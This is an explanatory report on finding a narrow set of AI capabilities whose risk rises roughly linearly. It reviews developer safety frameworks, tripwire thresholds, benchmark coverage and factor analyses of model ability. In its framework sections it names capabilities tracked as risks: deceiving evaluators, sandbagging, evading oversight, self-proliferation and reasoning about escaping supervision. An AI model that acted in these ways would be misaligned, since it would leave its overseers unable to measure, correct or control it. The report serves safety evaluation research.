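# Narrow capability sets whose risk grows roughly linearly with capability: how to identify and measure them

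## What is the question, and where does it come from?

A narrow capability set is a short list of AI capabilities that stands in for all the abilities that affect how much harm a system could cause. AI developers and government institutes already test new models for dangerous skills, such as planning work with pathogens or breaking into computer networks. But they lack a theory of how few skills they could track and still know how the overall danger is changing, or of whether the danger grows in proportion to models' improvement on those skills.

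The question in this form comes from Lizka Vaintrob, in *Lizka's Quick takes*, a thread of short notes that she opened in 2021 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, posted the note in question on 1 February 2025 and warned that she had written it very quickly. She found it hard to tell how fast the field was moving towards the kind of AI that worried her. People ran together different kinds of very powerful AI, she wrote, and progress on benchmarks came apart from progress on the things that mattered. (A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them, usually the share that a model solves.)

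To sort this out, she drew two axes, one for how general the best models are and one for how able they are on the relevant capabilities. Others had made a similar distinction. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a taxonomy of levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) in which performance is how well a system does a given task compared with humans, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) repeats that taxonomy's example of a system with high performance but low generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a narrow "Virtuoso", the level for 99th-percentile skill, whereas the general systems of about 2024 reached only the "Emerging" level.

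After drawing the axes, Vaintrob stated her question twice. She first asked for key narrow capabilities such that "the risks from models grow ~linearly as they improve on those capabilities". She then asked for "the narrowest set of capabilities for which we capture basically all the relevant info" when the axes show average ability on the set and coverage of it, and risk is plotted as the best models advance. These are different requests, because the first concerns the shape of the risk curve and the second concerns how much relevant information a short list leaves out.

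She offered two candidates. The first was "Everything necessary for AI R&D", meaning research and development on AI itself. The second was long-horizon planning together with technical skills, which she followed with a question mark. In a footnote she wondered whether something narrower than AI R&D might do, perhaps machine-learning engineering alone. The AI R&D set may not be narrow, because "everything necessary" could include writing code, designing experiments, judging which results to believe, and much else.

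Vaintrob did not want any particular benchmark on the horizontal axis. She worried that companies focus on benchmarks in ways that make the scores less meaningful, and three days later she added a list of other ways benchmarks are misleading. She proposed placing rough "true" milestones along the axis instead, guessing how risk changes from one to the next, and estimating a model's position from several metrics together. She acknowledged that nobody knows how far apart the milestones are, or how close a half-completed milestone is to a completed one. She also considered tracking AI's effects in the world directly, but thought that they depend on many things besides AI and that robust early signs of them are harder to find.

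One substantive reply came on 6 February 2025 from a commenter posting as Denkenberger, who recalled a claim in *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. The claim was that an AI superhuman only at AI programming would be very risky because it could improve itself repeatedly. Denkenberger doubted that programming would be enough and thought the system would also need roughly human-level ability in some other areas, such as planning and deception, though the resulting set "could be relatively narrow overall". Neither the claim nor the doubt is based on a measurement, and the disagreement shows that the choice of set depends on how one expects harm to come about.

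### The terms

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best, while a propensity is what it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the difference into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

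P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve of this kind by a falling one. The product is hill-shaped, so too little or too much of the tendency lowers the chance of success. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an overcautious system errs by taking the certain $10 and a reckless one by taking the 1% chance of $500.

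Across six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. They deliberately used easy tasks so that lack of skill would not hide propensities, and the relative importance of the two may differ on harder tasks. *PropensityBench* (2025) also suggests that capability alone is not enough to predict behaviour. It compared models' scores for unsafe tendencies with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, and found the two largely unrelated.

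No capability set, then, can include everything relevant to risk. Vaintrob's question makes sense only if propensities stay fixed while capability varies, or if the analyst assumes the worst about them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends assuming the worst, by treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or its own aims were bad. That rule suits safety decisions, but it overstates the expected harm from a well-behaved model, so a set that works under the worst-case assumption may not work for forecasting.

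A threat model describes a path from a capability to a harm, including who acts and which steps must succeed. For example, a criminal group might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, turn the flaw into a working attack, lock the records and collect a ransom. If the group can already do everything except find the flaw, that step is the bottleneck, and progress on the other steps changes little. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, developers ask who the attackers are, what they want and what an AI system would let them do that they couldn't do before. Developers use the answers to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards.

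Risk means expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each harmful event's probability multiplied by its size. A 1% chance per year of an event that costs $1 billion is a risk of $10 million a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes risk in terms of likelihood and severity, and notes that developers commonly use capability as a proxy for them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls this proxy "imperfect", but capability is easier to evaluate than risk. In the hospital case, for example, the same model carries more risk when anyone can use it than when only ten vetted researchers can, and less once the hospital has fixed its software.

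Finally, the frontier is the best performance that any model has reached at a given date, though usage varies. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* uses the word loosely for models that are near or above the average ability of the most capable existing models and that also differ from other models in scale or design. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary shifts as the technology changes and as people give models different tools and permissions.

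### The question stated exactly

Vaintrob left her terms informal. The version below is a reconstruction that goes beyond her note, and her sentences would bear other readings.

We score a model from 0 to 1 on each of the n capabilities in a set S, and write the scores as x₁ to xₙ. Average ability, A, is the mean of these scores. Coverage, C, is the share of capabilities in S on which the model passes a stated bar, say 0.8. Test coverage, by contrast, is the share of risk-relevant capabilities that a suite of tests examines at all. If ten capabilities are relevant to risk and the suite examines six, test coverage is 60%, whatever any model scores.

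Her question then contains two claims about S, both with propensities, access and defences held fixed.

- **Sufficiency.** Once A and C are known, further facts about the model's capabilities hardly change the estimate of risk. In symbols, with R for risk, E[R | A, C, all other capabilities] ≈ E[R | A, C].
- **Linearity.** Equal steps in A add equal amounts of risk: R ≈ r + kA, where r is the risk at A = 0 and k is a constant.

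Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose that risk equals 100 × A³ and depends on no other capability. Sufficiency holds, but linearity fails, because raising A from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 5.6 units of risk, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 29.6. Now suppose that risk equals 10A + 10B, where B is ability at something outside the set. With B fixed, every increase of 0.1 in A adds one unit, so linearity holds. But two models with the same A can differ in risk by as much as 10 units, and measuring only the set would not reveal the difference.

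Linearity also requires more of the measurement scale than sufficiency does. If someone replaces A with its square, the new number carries the same information, so sufficiency still holds, but a straight line drawn against A becomes a curve. Linearity therefore needs a scale with meaningful units. Lizka Vaintrob returned to this a year later in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), where she argued that most benchmark scores have no natural units.

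An invented example shows what averages hide. It has four capabilities: finding flaws in software, turning a flaw into a working attack, planning laboratory work, and persuading people. Model X is middling at all four. Model Y is perfect at the two software skills and hopeless at the other two, and Model Z is the reverse.

| | Finding flaws | Building attacks | Laboratory planning | Persuasion | Average ability | Coverage (bar 0.8) |
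|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Model Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Model Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

All three models have the same average. If a threat requires both software skills at 0.8 or better, Model Y can carry it out, but Models X and Z cannot. Coverage distinguishes Model Y from Model X, which is the reason for reporting it along with the average. But Models Y and Z have the same coverage as well as the same average, so neither number distinguishes them.

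Shrinking the set to the two software skills fixes this. Model Y then has an average of 1 and coverage of 100%, Model X has 0.5 and 0%, and Model Z has 0 and 0%. So a narrower set can be more informative about a given threat than a wider one, because the wider set averages in skills the threat does not need. But if a second threat depends on laboratory planning, the two-skill set does not cover it. How serious this tradeoff is in the search for "the narrowest set" depends on how many separate threats make up the total risk and whether they need the same skills.

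Existing attempts to measure ability with one number have the same problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) combines breadth and depth of skill into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as rising expected performance across a very broad range of tasks, and acknowledges that systems with similar scores may have very different capability profiles.

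*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) expresses each score as a distance from average human performance, measured in standard deviations of the human scores and capped so that extreme values do not dominate. It then reports the mean of these distances and their spread, which it calls the jaggedness index. In a worked example with two benchmarks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, for a mean of 0.49 and a spread of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so the mean rose to 1.38 and the spread fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method and leave proper estimates to later research. Like coverage, the jaggedness index would distinguish Model X from Model Y but not Model Y from Model Z, because neither measure shows which skills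 are strong. The full profile, which they publish alongside the index, does show this.

### What a small set would be good for

The most obvious benefit is cheaper testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes AI capabilities as broad, fast-moving and dependent on context. It says that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and asks for cheap ways to infer abilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory. If some short list of skills were sufficient, a tester could spend the whole budget examining those few thoroughly instead of many superficially.

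A short list might also give earlier warning. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the possibility that researchers would find scaling laws that predict dangerous capabilities from a model's training data, algorithm and computing power, so that developers could decide not to train some models. Such laws are easier to look for in five well-measured skills than in fifty poorly measured ones. But a list that omits the bottleneck for some threat will give no warning as that threat grows.

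Linearity would mean that equal increases in average ability, A, always add the same expected damage, which sufficiency alone does not guarantee. A regulator who knew how much damage each rise of 0.05 added could use the trend in A to predict next year's extra risk and work out how much a safeguard must achieve to cancel it. Without linearity, the trend would still show whether risk is rising or falling, but risk could start growing much faster even while A rose steadily.

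## Which capabilities do existing safety frameworks test, and how were they chosen?

Developers and regulators had to decide what to test before anyone had a theory of which capabilities matter. Their lists are therefore implicit answers to Vaintrob's question, although nobody tried to make them as short as possible or to pick capabilities for which risk rises in proportion to ability.

One of the earliest lists, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), has nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model has situational awareness if it can identify facts about itself and its surroundings, such as whether someone is testing it. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers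 and keep running there.

The nine capabilities differ in how directly they lead to harm. Cyber-offence and weapons acquisition are close to the harm itself, while many projects, both harmful and useful, would need planning and situational awareness. A model that improves at planning will probably improve at cyber-offence as well, so an average over all nine would count planning more than once. Shevlane and colleagues did not propose such an average, but anyone building one has to account for the overlap.

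In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned part of this list into working tests. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Those models are now several generations old, so the paper's lasting contribution is its tests.

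### What developers and the EU track

Companies' own lists are shorter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) reviews the safety policies of twelve developers for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Nine of them monitor two to four areas, drawn from cyber-offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

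The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The categories have thresholds called High and Critical. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, if OpenAI releases it externally, safeguards against misuse. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about Critical capabilities.

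Some of these thresholds are fairly concrete. One for self-improvement is met when a generational advance, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, takes a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model at the Critical level as one that, when suitably equipped, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without a human directing it at every stage.

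Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. About three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out such capabilities, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That uncertainty was enough for the company to pause some work on Astra at that stage.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* also introduced research categories for capabilities that OpenAI wants to understand better before tracking them formally. These include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of the framework but no longer is. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

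The list may change again. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

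Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) set thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI R&D, and kept cyber operations under review without one. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026 and removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic gave extensive public reasons for this, whereas Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened some of their commitments without clear justification.

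Of the twelve, only Google DeepMind covered all four areas the SaferAI reviewers looked for. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation and machine-learning R&D. It also sets exploratory levels for instrumental reasoning, meaning here a model's ability to work out steps, such as escaping supervision, that would help it pursue aims its developer does not share. On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its announcement of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to introduce version 3.1, which adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains.

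DeepMind's threshold definitions have become less precise over time. Version 2.0 of its framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of its R&D threshold, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind also merged the older version's two cyber thresholds, which had quantitative benchmarks, into one. Looser definitions may be easier to keep up to date, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge how far a model is from a threshold.

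The European Union took a broader approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code covers four main systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists the 13 model capabilities and nine propensities that developers should consider under the Code. The capabilities include automated AI R&D and evading human oversight, but also processing images and sound, using tools, and controlling physical systems.

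A long list like the EU's is less likely to miss something, but averaging ability across it has the same weakness that appeared earlier with the two-skill threat. A model that learned to read charts would score higher even if it had become no better at anything dangerous.

### How they made their choices

OpenAI's published criteria say it tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

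Two of these conditions can exclude capabilities that a sufficient set would need to include. A company can't write a usable threshold for something it can't measure, but an ability can add to risk even if no one has a test for it. A rule that requires immediate or irreversible harm will tend to leave out damage that builds up slowly, which may be how persuasion does most of its harm.

Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta both state criteria, but neither explains why the categories it left out fail to meet them. Cohere did explain its exclusions: it said it left out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because the research on them was immature. Immature research is a reason to be unsure how large these risks are, but it doesn't show that they are small.

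*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed public attempt to derive a list of capabilities from criteria. A tripwire is a capability that could pose a serious risk of catastrophe and would therefore require a developer to adopt strong, possibly costly safeguards. Companies had already proposed several tripwires without explaining how they chose them. Karnofsky did not blame them, because thorough research might have taken years while AI kept improving.

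He wanted each tripwire to have a plausible threat model and very high potential for damage, meaning a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard enough to need preparation, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, and its description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test.

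A capability qualifies as a tripwire only if the damage would remain high after society has had time to respond, which excludes many capabilities. For example, AI that is very useful for fraud might not qualify, because banks could react to early cases by investing in better detection. But the fraud would still cause some expected harm, so even a list of well-chosen tripwires can leave out part of the total risk.

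Karnofsky ended up with six:

- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
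- automating or dramatically accelerating AI R&D.

Karnofsky kept the list short partly by leaving out capabilities for which another tripwire would be a good proxy or early warning. For instance, AI that could do research on its own in many fields might create many different risks, but he included only research on AI itself. This is close to what Vaintrob was looking for, since one capability stands in for several others. But his choice rests on judgement, and he offered no measurements of how well AI R&D predicts the others.

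The table compares the lists by whether each gives a capability an entry of its own.

| List | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber offence | AI R&D | Persuasion | Deception or evading oversight | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine capabilities of 2023 | Yes, under weapons acquisition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as self-improvement | No | Research category | Research category |
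| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes | Under review, no threshold | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory levels | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karnofsky's tripwires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence and AI R&D appear in all the lists, although Anthropic had set no threshold for cyber. This agreement is weaker evidence that these three are the narrow set than it would be if six groups had chosen their lists independently. Karnofsky began from four domains because, as far as he knew, all the major efforts already fell into those or similar ones. Companies can also read each other's frameworks.

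*Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual practice. Early threat modelling helps to identify broad risk domains, and developers then work with experts to build detailed scenarios within them. These scenarios can show which skills matter within a domain, but they are unlikely to reveal a danger that falls outside all of the domains.

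In the SaferAI review, nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. The most developed that the reviewers found was xAI's five-step description of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. The reviewers scored only written commitments, and companies may do more in private. They disclose that SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks they reviewed, by the Emirati company G42.

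### From a category to a test

A category such as "biological weapons" is too broad to test directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers commonly use three types of assessment to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model that the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new model is safe too. This method takes few resources and works best with benchmarks that correlate strongly with wider abilities. The Forum warns that two models could perform similarly on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk. The comparison can also miss a new skill. For example, a model that can guide someone through hands-on laboratory work may deserve thorough testing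 even if its general scores are below the frontier.

A bottleneck assessment tests the skill that experts think attackers lack and need to cause severe harm. If novices usually fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether a model can help novices carry out laboratory procedures. If it can't, the bottleneck remains and the risk stays low regardless of the model's other capabilities.

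For a single threat, this is the closest current practice comes to a narrow capability set. But the conclusion depends on whether the experts chose the right bottleneck. If attackers could pay others to do the laboratory work, or if the real obstacle was obtaining materials, the test would measure the wrong thing.

In a threat simulation, the developer sets up a safe version of a long stretch of the attack, gives some novices access to the model and others none, and compares how often they succeed. The difference in success rates is the uplift, or how much the model improves on what people could do without it. The developer doesn't need to identify the bottleneck first. Simulations measure something closer to the harm, but they are hard to run and need enough participants to tell a real effect from chance.

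The Forum suggests using these assessments in order, starting with those that need the fewest resources. A comparison with an older model is usually enough for models well behind the frontier. If it is not, the developer looks for a remaining bottleneck and runs a simulation if it finds none. In practice, developers may run the assessments in parallel, and the distinction between a bottleneck test and a simulation is not always clear.

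Karnofsky proposed defining the difficult end of this range first. A "limit eval" is the hardest test of a capability that a developer could in principle run and base a decision on. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers could then design cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails one of these would almost certainly fail the limit eval.

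A model that passes an easy test may still lack the dangerous capability. Answering exam questions about pathogens may be necessary for guiding an amateur, but it is far from sufficient, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could do the rest. Easy tests are therefore informative while models are weak and become less so as models improve. Even a model that passes the limit eval under controlled conditions might not be able to cause harm in the world. Karnofsky advises assuming a strong possibility that such a model has the dangerous capability, because there would be no practical way left to check.

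### What public benchmarks cover

A list of capabilities is only useful to an outsider if public tests exist for the items on it. To measure this for the EU list, Prandi and colleagues reviewed which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report. They chose five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. This gave them 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

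Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. Prandi and colleagues then had three language models do the same and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels agreed best with the experts'. Agreement on capabilities, corrected for chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Gemini then labelled the whole collection, and one question could receive several labels.

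| Capability in the EU list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks adaptively | 169 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
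| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replicating, self-improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI R&D | 0 |

The largest number, in the first row, is misleading because most of those questions only describe pictures or diagrams in words. The other rows add up to 2,194 labels, so at most about 1.1% of the questions test any of those twelve capabilities. More than 100,000 questions instead count towards a propensity, the tendency to hallucinate, most of them only because the model classed a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

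These counts also show how easily test coverage can overstate how thorough a suite of tests is. The benchmarks have at least one question on ten of the 13 capabilities, a test coverage of 77%. If a capability counts only when at least 100 questions address it, coverage falls to 46%, and the six capabilities that remain include neither cyber offence nor CBRN. A minimum of 100 is arbitrary, and a hundred easy questions might be less informative than one good simulation, but a coverage figure means little without some minimum.

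The zeros are believable, since it is hard to see how a multiple-choice exam or a test of social bias could measure whether a model can replicate itself. The check against human experts adds little support. If only 31 of nearly 195,000 questions concern offensive cyber skills, a sample of 597 probably contained none of them, so the good overall agreement is almost no evidence of how well the model recognises rare categories.

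They describe a narrow sample, though. Prandi and colleagues left out benchmarks of coding accuracy and mathematics because they saw little direct relevance to safety. Their survey of what companies report includes SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, but it is not among the six benchmarks they analysed. Neither is SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Yet the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench as a common test of autonomous capabilities. For biological risk, it lists LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

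The sample also omits the specialised and often confidential evaluations that outside organisations run for developers. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that private tests do nothing for public accountability. That is a fair point about legal compliance, but the study does not establish which capabilities can be measured. It shows only that six popular benchmarks are poor tools for measuring them, and several were never meant for that purpose.

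TakeOverBench starts from the 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities and maps public benchmarks to each, rather than starting from benchmarks and working out what they cover. This makes it easier to see which capabilities have some public measure. But a benchmark can match a capability without being hard enough, or close enough to the real activity, for its score to track risk.

### Why the frameworks work in steps

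The companies' frameworks divide capability and risk into a few levels and attach safeguards to each, though both may rise smoothly. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal form as a pair of thresholds. When a key risk indicator (a measurable stand-in for risk, such as a benchmark score) reaches a given value, a matching indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach its own threshold. If the safeguards can't meet that threshold, the developer should stop development or deployment until they can.

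The main argument for this arrangement, as Karnofsky explains, is that commitments of the form "if a model has this capability, these safeguards must be in place" let developers prepare difficult safeguards in advance without slowing the technology before they need to. Some safeguards, such as security that can keep a well-resourced attacker from stealing a model, take a long time to build. They also require money and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

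A stepped response can be the right policy even when risk rises in a straight line with capability, so the existence of thresholds is no evidence about whether risk itself moves in steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that expected harm is $100 million a year multiplied by average ability A, and that a safeguard costs $30 million a year and prevents 90% of the harm. The safeguard saves 90 × A million dollars a year, so it is worth buying only once A passes one third. At A = 0.3 it saves $27 million, which is less than it costs, and at A = 0.4 it saves $36 million, which is more.

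The example also shows that a developer would need to know the slope of the risk curve, the cost of the safeguard and how well it works to put the threshold in the right place. The companies have published very little of this. Eight of the twelve in the SaferAI review scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers, which could raise the risk even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

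Some developers make the jumps between levels less abrupt. Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. Extra levels, like those it added in 2026, also make each jump smaller. If a company kept adding levels, its safeguards would increase almost smoothly with capability, but each level would need its own definition and test.

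On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. To measure progress, it is considering perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model, possibly combined with other tests. The thresholds would then be based on general ability rather than a list of dangerous skills.

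## Does a single score for general capability already carry the information?

OpenAI's idea of tying safeguards to general ability would work only if dangerous skills rise and fall with a model's other abilities. If they did, the narrowest capability set would have a single member, and almost any good test would be enough. Most researchers who have looked for such a common dimension in benchmark scores, using methods from the study of human intelligence, have found one. But they looked mainly at tests of mathematics, coding, language and general knowledge, so their findings don't establish whether dangerous skills follow the same dimension.

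### How one number can summarise many tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence", written g, explained it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

Four invented models show what "accounts for" means. Each takes two tests, and the average score on each test is 50.

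| | Mathematics | Biology | Sum of distances from average | Difference between distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 20 | 40 | −40 | −20 |
| Model L | 40 | 20 | −40 | +20 |
| Model M | 60 | 80 | +40 | −20 |
| Model N | 80 | 60 | +40 | +20 |

Model K is 30 points below average in mathematics and 10 below in biology, which gives a sum of −40 and a difference of −20. The sum and the difference together contain all the information in the original scores, but the models differ much more in the sum. The squares of the sums add up to 6,400 and the squares of the differences to 1,600, so the sum accounts for 80% of the variation.

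This is a small-scale example of principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. It then finds the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation without correlating with the first, and continues until no variation is left. Analysts usually convert every test to the same units beforehand.

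The correlation between the two tests here is 0.6, where 1 would mean that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 that they have no linear relation. If every pair among n tests had the same positive correlation r, the first component would account for a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If two tests have a correlation of 0.6, the first component holds 80% of the variation, as in the table. If ten tests all have correlations of 0.5 with each other, it holds 55%. A first component can therefore hold most of the variation even when the tests agree only moderately.

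Factor analysis looks similar but makes a claim about causes. It assumes that a hidden ability, g, produces part of every score and that the rest is specific to the test:

x = ℓg + e.

Here x is a model's standardised score on one test, ℓ (the "loading") is how strongly that test depends on g, and e is everything else. If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their correlations should be the pairwise products 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. With four or more tests, a researcher can compare these predictions with the real correlations and reject the theory if they don't match. Principal component analysis only rearranges the data, so it can't be rejected this way.

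The two methods also give different percentages. In the three-test example, the factor explains 65% of the variation, while the first principal component would explain 76%, because the component includes some of the variation specific to each test.

### How many dimensions the studies find

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that ability was not a single trait. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation in performance, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The factor model fit the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models, and the language models date from the GPT-3 era.

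They found that models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single score for general capability can't show that one ability is higher and the other lower.

Other early work found one dominant dimension. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, ran a principal component analysis on 77 models that had no instruction tuning. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. They also cite a study by Ilić in which one factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac, in a later study of 591 models, put the general factor at about 66% and preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence.

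These counts conflict less than they seem to. The average correlation between Burnell's tasks was 0.56. When correlations vary, using their average as r in the formula above gives the minimum share of variation that the first component explains. The first component would therefore have explained at least 58% of the variation in Burnell's data, even though the same data produced three factors. *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for evaluating AI systems, treats the disagreement as a sign that such studies do not yet meet the preconditions for discovering the structure of ability, including a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities.

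Ruan and colleagues also used their components to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over many steps. The prediction was accurate, even though it used only models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is modest support for sufficiency, since a few numbers from simple tests predicted performance on more complex work. Programming ability drove the agent scores, which suggests that the best summary depends on what one wants to predict.

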